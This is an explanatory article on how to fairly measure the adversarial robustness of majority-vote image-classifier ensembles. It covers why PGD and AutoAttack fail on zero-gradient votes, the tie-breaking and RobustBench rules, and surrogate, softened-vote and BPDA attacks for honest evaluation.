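# Fair robustness evaluation of voting ensembles that standard attacks cannot target

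## What does a robustness score measure, and what is a voting ensemble?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Small deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a neural network return the wrong label. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. Since 2013 they have proposed many defences, most of which others soon broke. They usually score a defence by attacking it and counting the pictures it still labels correctly. One family of defences, called voting ensembles, runs several networks on the same picture and returns the label that most of them predict. Standard attacks have trouble with this kind of vote, so a high score can mean that the defence is strong or only that the attack failed to work properly.

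### The threat model

No classifier is robust against an attacker who can do anything, because that attacker could replace the picture with another one. Every robustness claim therefore assumes a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The most common test case uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 images held out for testing. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel), each running from 0 to 255. The attacker may move every one of those numbers up or down by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is a limit of 8/255, and because it caps the largest single change, the literature calls it an L-infinity limit. In symbols, close to those of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable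 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an image $x'$ is an adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ with label $y$ if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\epsilon$ the limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this sort match real attackers poorly. They defend them because they are exact, and because a classifier that fails here will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

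The attacker's knowledge matters as much as how far the image may change. In a white-box evaluation, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box evaluation, the attacker can at most submit images and see the output, which may be the full set of class probabilities or only the predicted label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that researchers use these terms loosely, so it is safer to state exactly what the attacker sees.

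A network's accuracy can be much lower under a white-box attack than under a black-box one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. An attack with full access to the network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. They also ran the same attack on a surrogate, a separately trained copy that the attacker can differentiate, and fed the resulting images to the original network. Its accuracy was then 64.2%, or 86.0% when the surrogate had been trained only on ordinary images. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold, so Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the defence.

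### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Ordinary accuracy asks whether the classifier is right on each test image. Robust accuracy asks whether it is right on each test image and on every allowed alteration of it:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_j + \delta) = y_j\}.$$

The term in braces is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 0 if any allowed change $\delta$ causes an error, and the sum averages these minimums over the $N$ test images.

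Nobody can compute that minimum by brute force. Even if the attacker uses only whole-number pixel values, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ candidates for one image. So evaluators search for adversarial examples instead, and the search can err only by missing ones that exist. If an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on it. If it finds none, a stronger attack might still succeed, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound may be very loose.

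Unlike most measurements in machine learning, a robustness score is biased in the defence's favour, and testing on ten times as many images would not help if the attack is weak. Accuracy on a held-out test set, by contrast, is an unbiased estimate that improves with more images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "obscurity" for the gap between the true risk and the risk that a particular attack reveals. PixelDefend, a defence of the time, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original evaluation at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Uesato's group reduced this to below 10% using a search that needs no exact gradients, so at least 65 points of the original score were obscurity.

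The gap between measured and true robust accuracy is occasionally known to be small, though most defences have no proven lower bound. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose robust accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

### The standard attacks

Most attacks use gradients to search for inputs that increase a loss $L(x, y)$. The attacker chooses a loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label $y$, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the loss, and how fast. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry's group established as the standard attack, runs as follows.

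1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity limit only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Clip any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
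5. Go back to step 2 until the budget of steps runs out.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one update,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big),$$

with $\Pi$ for the clipping. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Their network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one big step, then 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network was the same throughout; only the effort of the attacker changed.

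PGD has settings that a careless or hopeful evaluator can get wrong. Croce and Hein traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when a network is very confident. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that runs without any tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that halves whenever progress stalls.
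- APGD-T is the same search aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss (the difference of logits ratio) that does not change when someone rescales the network's outputs.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into another class, again with gradients.
- Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that improve the attack's loss, so it needs the network's scores but no gradients.

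An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This per-image worst case is stricter than using only the best single attack. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the four attacks, in the order above, separately left accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together 44.04%. So the best single attack failed on 24 of the 10,000 test images where another attack succeeded. The published score for that network was 47.04%.

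The four parts contribute unequally. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched them on one by one, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. On three ordinary robust networks, the two APGD attacks accounted for practically all the broken images. On a fourth, whose defence obscures its gradients, adding Square raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%. Varied attacks therefore help when gradients are misleading, but four may not be enough. Croce and Hein themselves proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test". A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had warned that existing attacks with default settings are tuned to existing defences and may well fail on a new one. They asked for adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

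### Three ways to combine members

An ensemble feeds the same input to several models, called its members, and combines their outputs. The members can differ in many ways. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combines one ordinary network with two that store their numbers in very few bits. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses up to 72 members, each trained on images that were first rotated, shifted, denoised or otherwise transformed.

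Member $i$ produces a raw score for each class $c$, the logit $z_i(x)_c$. The softmax function turns a member's logits into probabilities $p_i(x)_c$ that add up to one. With $n$ members, the three common rules are

$$\text{logit sum:}\quad \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(x)_c$$

$$\text{probability averaging:}\quad \arg\max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)_c$$

$$\text{majority vote:}\quad \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k z_i(x)_k = c\}.$$

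"Averaging" is ambiguous, because Meng's group offers both averaged logits and averaged probabilities as options. The two differ in when the softmax is applied. In probability averaging, as *Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes it, each member applies the softmax before the outputs are averaged.

The rules can disagree on the same input. For example, an ensemble might have three members and two classes, the true one and a rival. Two members score the true class above the rival by a margin of 1, and the third scores the rival above the true class by a margin of 5.

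| | True class, logit | Rival, logit | True class, probability | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | true class |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | true class |
| Member 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.007 | rival |
| Combined | 2 | 5 | 0.490 (average) | 2 to 1 for the true class |

The vote gets this input right, while the logit sum gets it wrong by a wide margin. Probability averaging gets it narrowly wrong, and would have been right if the first two margins had been 1.1 instead of 1. The softmax caps what one member can contribute, so a third member with a margin of 50 would hardly move the average further, but it would dominate the logit sum. Multiplying all of a member's logits by ten changes none of its own predictions, but gives it ten times the weight in the sum. This scaling has no effect on a vote. However, a vote also discards information that may be useful. If all the signs in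 the example were reversed, the logit sum would be right and the vote would be wrong.

Something like the first case does occur. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, summed the logits of three networks, each trained by a different method to resist attack, and then attacked the sum. On the resulting images, two of the networks were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time. The third was right 48.8% of the time and pulled the sum towards the wrong class, so the ensemble was right only 51.9% of the time.

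### Ties

A vote also needs a rule for breaking ties, which papers tend to pass over quickly. With ten classes, three members can predict three different labels, so that each label gets one vote. Devvrit and colleagues then return the prediction of a randomly chosen member, and they repeat each ensemble experiment two to four times and report the mean. Other evaluators might count every tie as an error, or leave the choice to the software, where the usual function for finding a maximum returns the first one in the list. On CIFAR-10, "airplane" (class 0) would then win every tie it is in, and "truck" (class 9) would lose every one.

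The choice of tie rule changes the score. Suppose that after an attack on 1,000 images, at least two of three members are right on 500, and another 60 end in a three-way tie that includes the true class. Counting ties as errors gives 50%, a random pick gives 52% on average, and always favouring the true class gives 56%. These numbers are invented, but Devvrit and colleagues report that their first voting ensemble gains only about two and a half points over its best member (57.32% against 54.86%), so an evaluation needs to state its tie rule. A random rule also fits poorly with the definition of robust accuracy, which is based on the worst case, because an attacker who can submit the same tied image several times will eventually get a wrong label.

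In an ensemble of two, every disagreement is a tie, so the tie rule decides the outcome. This may be why Sen and colleagues found averaging better for ensembles of two and voting better for larger ones. That result is weak evidence, though, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke Sen and colleagues' defence the same year in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

### Why people vote

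In a vote, one bad member cannot decide the outcome alone. With an odd number of members, the true class wins whenever more than half of them predict it, so an attacker has to find a single change to the image that fools more than half of them at once. Even that may not be enough, because if three of five members are wrong but predict three different classes, the true class still wins with two votes. If the members have different weaknesses, a change that fools more than half of them may be rare or may not exist within the limit. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested by experiment.

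The same rule makes the defence hard to measure, because the vote count stays constant under almost every small change to the image, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences for text classifiers, had a similar problem. Voting ensembles scored better than logit sums in its tests, but the paper warns that comparing voting defences with others may be unfair while the literature lacks effective attacks on them. It recommends the logit sum for anyone who needs to prove that a defence works.

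## Why do standard attack suites fail on a majority vote?

Gradient attacks need an output that changes a little when the image changes a little. The members of an ensemble produce such outputs, but a majority vote counts only each member's top class. Suppose three members give the true class of a CIFAR-10 image probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and one small attack step lowers these to 0.54, 0.68 and 0.89. The average drops from 0.717 to 0.703, so an attack on the average is making progress, but the vote stays at 3 to 0 and provides no gradient to follow.

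A vote count changes only when a member changes its prediction, which here means its probability for the true class falls below 0.5. The attacker only has to change two of the three members' predictions, and the member at 0.55 is already close. But the vote counts don't show how close it is or which pixels to change.

The images at which a member switches from one class to another form its decision boundary. The boundaries of all the members together divide the space of images into regions. Inside a region every vote count is constant, and at a border some count jumps by a whole vote. The gradient of a count is therefore zero inside a region and undefined on a border, and an attack practically never lands exactly on a border. If $v_c(x)$ is the number of votes for class $c$, then any differentiable loss $L$ that an attacker computes from the votes has the gradient

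$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_c}\,\nabla_x v_c(x) = 0,$$

because every $\nabla_x v_c$ is zero. A cleverer loss changes only the first factor in each product, so it cannot help.

PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so when the gradient is zero, the image stays where it started, however many steps the attack runs. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, shows this with an attack that starts from the original image, where the measured robust accuracy stays at 1.00. With a random start, PGD at least tests one randomly altered image. Estimating the gradient by nudging some pixels and comparing the outputs also gives zero, unless a nudge happens to change the output.

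An evaluator may first encounter the problem as a software error. In PyTorch, the function that picks the highest-scoring class returns a whole number with no connection to the gradient computation, so a gradient attack on a plain vote stops with an error. If someone suppresses the error by returning zero gradients, the attack runs to the end and produces a misleadingly high robustness score.

### AutoAttack on raw vote counts

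AutoAttack needs one score per class. If an evaluator gives it the vote counts, it treats them as logits, and with three members and ten classes its losses can take only a few values. The targeted loss below uses the rival class as its target, and the margin is the true class's count minus the highest count among the other classes.

| Votes: true class, rival, third class | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits ratio | Targeted version | Margin |
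|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.37 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.72 | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

**APGD-CE.** Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability after the softmax. For a unanimous vote the softmax gives the true class a probability of only 0.69, so the weights in this formula are perfectly usable. They multiply gradients that are all zero. APGD also has a momentum term, which carries part of the previous move into the next one, but that does nothing for an attack that has never moved. What remains is the random starting point, which Melis and colleagues list among AutoAttack's standard techniques.

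**APGD-T.** The difference of logits ratio (DLR) comes in two versions, and only one of them divides by zero in a three-way tie. With $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ for the classes in descending order of score, the untargeted version is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

If three classes tie for first place, the denominator is zero. AutoAttack's code adds $10^{-12}$ to it, which prevents a crash but leaves the gradient at zero. The standard suite uses the targeted version,

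$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2},$$

where $t$ is the class that the attacker wants. This denominator is zero only in a four-way tie, which three members cannot produce. So division by zero is a side issue for the standard suite, and APGD-T fails because its loss is flat. It makes one run for each of nine target classes, which adds up to nine more random images to the test.

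Recent work on APGD doesn't solve this problem. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes a variant that needs little compute and is almost as effective as targeted APGD. Its simplest form starts with cross-entropy and switches to another loss later in the run. It too would have no gradient to follow on vote counts.

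**FAB.** To find the nearest boundary, FAB takes the difference between the scores of a target class and the true class, $d(x) = z_t(x) - z_y(x)$, approximates it by a straight line, and moves to where the line reaches zero. Under an L-infinity limit the smallest such move has size

$$\frac{|d(x)|}{\|\nabla_x d(x)\|_1}.$$

FAB estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the gap between two class scores by the size of that gap's gradient. For a unanimous vote of three models, that is 3 divided by 0, and no direction is better than any other. Croce and Hein note that FAB seems to work even on some models with gradient masking, but in their own results it failed on a network by Xiao and colleagues whose activation function is deliberately discontinuous. FAB left that network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, while Square reduced it to 20.44% and the whole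 suite to 18.50%.

Square needs no gradients, so it is the only attack in the suite that can still search, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It could build on many small improvements against the network by Xiao and colleagues, because that network still produced finely graded scores. A vote count changes only when a member flips, so Square keeps only the patches that flip one. It discards a patch that lowers the first member's score from 0.55 to 0.51, even though that patch brings the member most of the way to flipping.

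The problem gets worse if the evaluator passes on only the winning label. Square then gets no signal when the vote moves from 3–0 to 2–1, so it must flip the label from correct to wrong in a single step. Either way, a full AutoAttack run on a vote amounts to about ten random images plus a weakened Square attack.

### Milder obstacles in differentiable ensembles

Attacks on logit sums and probability averages can also fail, even though both have gradients. Researchers call these failures gradient masking too, but they have fixes that would not help attacks on a majority vote.

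One cause of attack failure is overconfidence, which shrinks the weights on the logit gradients in the cross-entropy gradient towards zero but leaves the logit gradients themselves intact. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. APGD-CE left an accuracy of 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on unaltered images, while an attack using the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. In a separate experiment with plain PGD, dividing the network's logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack far more effective, although the division changes none of the network's predictions.

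*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to two kinds of numerical error, rounding and underflow. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, once the true class leads by more than about 17 in the logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1. The gradient term for the true class then vanishes, so the attack pushes the rival classes up without pushing the true class down. If the lead grows to around 100, the weights on the rival classes also underflow to zero and the attack stops. The paper's remedy is to divide the logits by the gap between the two highest before computing the loss, but no such scaling helps when the true gradient is zero.

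Probability averaging has this problem within each member, because each member applies its own softmax. With two classes, the gradient of a member's probability $p$ is the gradient of its margin multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09 for the three members above, so the attack concentrates on the members that are easiest to flip, which is also useful for attacking the vote. A member at 0.9999 has a factor of 0.0001, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

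The members' gradients can also conflict. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases one member's loss by 5 and lowers the loss of each of the other two by 2. The summed loss rises by 1, so PGD raises the pixel, even though this makes two of the three members harder to fool. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) argues that several ensemble defences encourage such conflicts by design. GAL, for example, trains its members so that their gradients point in different directions, and DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made for another. Gradients that are merely perpendicular also slow an attack down. If eight members have mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length and the attack is limited by the L2 norm of the change, a step along the summed gradient raises each member's loss only $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 35%, as fast as a step aimed at that member alone.

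Because of cancellation, fooling an ensemble's combined output is also a different goal from fooling most of its members. Yu and colleagues found that logit-based ensembles could give a wrong answer while most of their members were still right. They also warn that an attack could fool most members while the combined output stays correct. Against a majority vote, the first outcome fails and the second usually succeeds. Their own attack reweights the members as it runs. The vote itself has no gradients to cancel, so cancellation arises only when the attacker replaces the vote with something differentiable.

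### Randomness, and the suite AutoAttack recommends for it

Some ensembles draw their members at random for each query, and others add noise to the image, so the gradient differs from one query to the next. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to this case by averaging 20 gradients at the same image, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a slight variation in the model can stop them from fooling it. They kept Square in their experiments, but reduced its iterations from 5,000 to 1,000 and used 20 queries to judge each change.

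This worked well on the randomised defences in their paper. For an ensemble of five noisy networks by Wang and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell from a published 51.48% to 45.56%. But Square contributed little. When run alone, it reduced accuracy only from 82.39% on unaltered images to 78.61%. The released software's "rand" version, for random models, contains only two gradient attacks, APGD-CE and the untargeted APGD-DLR.

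Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built defences that exploit this gap. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The combined model is fully differentiable, and the front end hardly changes the image. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 network with such a front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square reduced accuracy to 1%, and PGD with gradients that skip the front end reduced it to 0%.

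On a single model, the suite succeeded only because of Square. Square also failed against a randomised ensemble of three such models, which picks one of them at random for each query. The gap was widest for classifiers adversarially trained with a limit of 2/255. All accuracies below are under attacks with a limit of 8/255.

| | Unaltered images | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square added | Examples made without the front end |
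|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Randomised ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The best score at the time on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, was 71.1%. An ensemble that an informed attacker can break on four images out of five would have ranked first by almost 20 points.

AutoAttack checks whether a model is random, but Boytsov and colleagues describe the result as an "easy-to-miss warning" that suggests the "rand" version. Following that advice would have made the evaluation slightly worse, because the "rand" version has no Square attack. The ensemble would have scored 92.4%, instead of the 90.8% they got by adding Square.

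Randomness alone did not cause the failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomised ensembles from three different architectures with adversarial training but no front ends. PGD without averaging left accuracies of 64% to 67%, while AutoAttack reduced them to 29%, 42% and 47%, depending on the training limit, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual members under PGD. The suite therefore works against random choice if the gradients are informative, and against poor gradients if Square gets consistent scores, but it fails when a defence provides neither. Boytsov and colleagues did not test a majority vote, but a vote among randomly drawn members would have both zero gradients and inconsistent vote counts, so the suite would very likely fail there too.

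### How AutoAttack chooses its examples

AutoAttack's bookkeeping is also a weakness on random models. Researchers noticed the symptoms in diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classifying. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reported that the standard version of AutoAttack was sometimes stronger than the "rand" version against its random defence. The paper therefore ran both and published the lower accuracy.

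*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024, published at ICLR 2025) attributes this failure to how AutoAttack chooses between the altered image and the original after each attack. It classifies the altered image only once, which is unreliable when the model is random. An image that fools the model 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being discarded.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed AutoAttack's code to classify each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. They report in the notes to their corrected version, *AutoAttackFix*, that this raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points on purification models. AutoAttack's results were then close to those of PGD with averaged gradients. The main branch of the official software contained the faulty selection when they wrote the paper, so evaluators of random defences should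 say which version of the code they used.

The same fault affects an ordinary vote with random tie-breaking. Suppose an attack finds an image on which three members vote for three different classes, one of them the true class. A random pick is wrong with probability 2/3, so AutoAttack's single check keeps the image with probability 2/3. If the evaluator then classifies the kept image again, the new pick is also wrong with probability 2/3. The measured error is therefore 4/9, or 44%, although the real error rate on that image is 67%.

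Evaluators of purification defences have partly moved away from AutoAttack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. Its main test is 200 steps of PGD with 20 averaged gradients. It still runs AutoAttack, with gradients computed through the whole defence, for comparisons with adversarial training.

### What RobustBench accepts

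When RobustBench launched in 2021, it responded to such problems by excluding classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, classifiers with random outputs, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. The organisers argued that, in defences without a proof of robustness, these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard evaluation for these defences became available.

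A plain majority vote fails the gradient condition, and it also fails the randomness condition if it breaks ties or draws its members at random. The rule on optimisation loops matters only if the voting defence also runs such a loop, for example to clean each image before its members classify it. AutoAttack's score for a majority vote would therefore carry little information, but failing these conditions does not show that votes are weak.

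A developer who wants a ranked score can submit the same members combined by logit sum or probability averaging, but RobustBench then ranks a different classifier. The vote and the substitute rule can each be right where the other is wrong, so the ranked score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the vote's robustness. Measuring that robustness requires an adaptive attack designed for the vote.

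A model can meet the conditions for a standard attack suite and still get an inaccurate score. The single model with a front end that Boytsov and colleagues studied is differentiable, always gives the same output for the same input and has no inner loop, but the standard AutoAttack suite overstated its robust accuracy by about 26 points.

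## How can a majority vote be attacked when its gradient is zero?

A white-box attacker gets no gradient from a majority vote but can still differentiate the members behind it. The useful quantity is a member's margin, the gap between its logit for the true class $y$ and its highest logit for any other class:

$$m_i(x) = z_i(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_i(x)_c.$$

The margin is positive while member $i$ is right and negative when it is wrong, and small changes to the image move it by small amounts. Attacks on votes therefore push margins down. At each step they follow a weighted sum of margin gradients,

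$$g = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \nabla_x m_i(x),$$

and then they run the real vote on the altered image. The attacks differ mainly in the weights $w_i$, which set how hard a step pushes on each member. With two classes this formula is exact. With more classes, most of the attacks also push a little on classes other than the strongest rival.

### Attacking a sum or an average in place of the vote

The simplest construction replaces the vote with a surrogate. Devvrit and colleagues describe the version that uses the logit sum:

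1. Add up the members' logits, which gives an ordinary differentiable classifier.
2. Run PGD or any other white-box attack on that classifier.
3. Feed the altered image to the real majority vote, and count a success only if the vote is wrong.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through every member, so 100 steps against three members require 300 of each. An attack on an ensemble that actually uses the logit sum requires the same number of passes.

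Attacks through a surrogate model are often weak. Tramèr and colleagues explain that two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if they started from different random weights, so an image that fools one may not fool the other. They make an exception for a surrogate that is nearly identical to the defence. The logit-sum surrogate comes close to that because it uses the defence's own members, with the same weights, and changes only the last step.

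That last step can still make the attack fail. In the earlier example, the three members have margins of +1, +1 and −5. Their logits sum to a margin of −3, so the surrogate already misclassifies the input, and an attack that stops once it fools the surrogate would stop here. But the vote is still correct by 2 to 1. The attacker needed to flip only one more member, and both remaining members had margins of only 1.

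Continuing the attack after the surrogate is wrong helps only partly. Cross-entropy still has a useful gradient at that point, but the logit sum weights all members equally, so a third of the weight still goes to the member that is already wrong. Another common loss, by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), is the margin cut off at $-\kappa$ for a chosen confidence $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, this loss is constant once the surrogate is wrong, so its gradient is zero and the attack stops.

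The attack can also lose a success it has already found. If the margins are −1, −1 and +5, the vote is already wrong, but the summed logits still favor the right answer by 3, so the attack continues and may bring one of the first two members back to the right answer. An evaluator should therefore run the real vote on every intermediate image, which takes no extra forward passes because the members' logits are already available. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar against an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, counting a success at any step of PGD rather than only the last.

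Averaging probabilities gives a better surrogate in the first case, because the softmax limits how much the third member can contribute. Devvrit and colleagues trace the logit-sum attack to Tramèr's group, who broke the voting defence EMPIR. But Tramèr's group averaged the three members' class probabilities rather than summing their logits, and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average.

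Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that this loss is not consistent, meaning that a higher value does not always indicate a stronger attack. Suppose there are two classes, and one altered image leaves the members with true-class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, while another leaves 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99. Only the second image fools the vote. But the average probabilities are 0.37 and 0.63, so the loss is higher for the first image, and a perfect optimiser would choose it. The attack still broke EMPIR, and they left finding a better loss as an exercise for the reader.

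With two classes and an odd number of members, the attacker can minimise the median of the members' margins. This loss is consistent because the vote is wrong exactly when the median is negative. However, its gradient comes from only one member at a time, the one with the median margin. With ten classes, the loss is no longer consistent, because the wrong members may split their votes among other classes and leave the true class with the most votes.

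The same kind of substitution has worked on other combining rules. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence combines its predictions with an operator called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, and PGD then reliably reduced the model's accuracy. That result alone could mean either that CrossMax had provided all the robustness or that it had only masked the gradients. Transferring the altered images back to the original defence tests this, because CrossMax should have resisted them if it provided real robustness. Many of the images still worked, so the paper attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

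### Softening each vote

A closer surrogate keeps the structure of the vote but lets each member split its vote between classes. The softened count for class $c$ is

$$\hat v_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_i(x)/T\big)_c,$$

where $T$ is a temperature that the attacker chooses. As $T$ approaches zero, each member gives its whole vote to its top class, as in the real vote. At $T = 1$ the rule is the same as probability averaging. At a very high $T$ the softmax is almost a straight line, and the rule behaves like the logit sum.

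With two classes, a member with margin $m$ gets the weight $s(1-s)/T$, where $s$ is its softened vote for the true class. The table lists this weight at three temperatures.

| Margin | $T = 10$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.249 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.235 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.0249 | 0.197 | 0.00045 |
| 2 | 0.0248 | 0.105 | 0.00000002 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, because PGD uses the sign of the gradient, not its size. At $T = 10$ all members count about equally. At $T = 0.1$ a member with a margin of 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one at 0.5, and more than 4,000 times as much as one at 1. This weighting usually suits an attacker, because the member nearest its boundary is often the easiest to flip.

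The softened vote works poorly when the member closest to flipping cannot be flipped within the attack's limit. If that member's margin drops to 0.1 and stays there, the softened vote keeps directing the attack at it and gives little weight to a member at 0.5 that might have flipped in a few steps. The weights are also symmetric around zero, so a member that has just become wrong, with a margin of −0.1, gets as much weight as one at +0.1.

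A low temperature also worsens the softmax's rounding problems. Dividing the logits by 0.1 makes rounding set in at a lead of about 1.7 instead of 17, and underflow at about 10 instead of 100. An overconfident network can easily exceed both thresholds. No single temperature avoids all of these failures, but an evaluator can run the attack at several temperatures and score the ensemble by the worst result for each image. This requires one full attack per temperature.

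### Real votes forward, smooth votes backward

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a third option in 2018, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A gradient computation has two halves. The forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels. BPDA uses the real defence on the forward pass and swaps in a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. For a majority vote it works like this:

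1. Run all members on the current image, count the real votes, and compute the loss from the counts.
2. On the way back, treat each member's vote as if it had been $\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)$.
3. Take a PGD step along the resulting gradient, and repeat.

BPDA applies to votes because the general method allows any differentiable function that is close to the original step, and a softened vote is one. Devvrit and colleagues ruled it out because they took it to cover only steps that resemble the identity function, such as a filter that returns nearly the same image. The 2018 paper opens with that special case.

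The 2018 paper found that using the approximation on both passes was much less effective than BPDA against one defence, and useless against another. For a vote the difference should be much smaller, because the vote comes at the very end. When the awkward component sits in front of a network, replacing it on the forward pass changes the input to every later layer. After a vote there is only the loss. The two gradients are

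$$\text{softened vote:}\;\; \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_c}\Big|_{\hat v}\nabla_x \hat v_c, \qquad \text{BPDA:}\;\; \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_c}\Big|_{v}\nabla_x \hat v_c,$$

and they differ only in whether the attacker evaluates the loss's slope at the softened counts $\hat v$ or at the real counts $v$. With two classes and cross-entropy, that slope multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number, so PGD takes exactly the same step either way. With ten classes, the real counts change how the push is divided among the rivals, in favour of a class that already has a vote.

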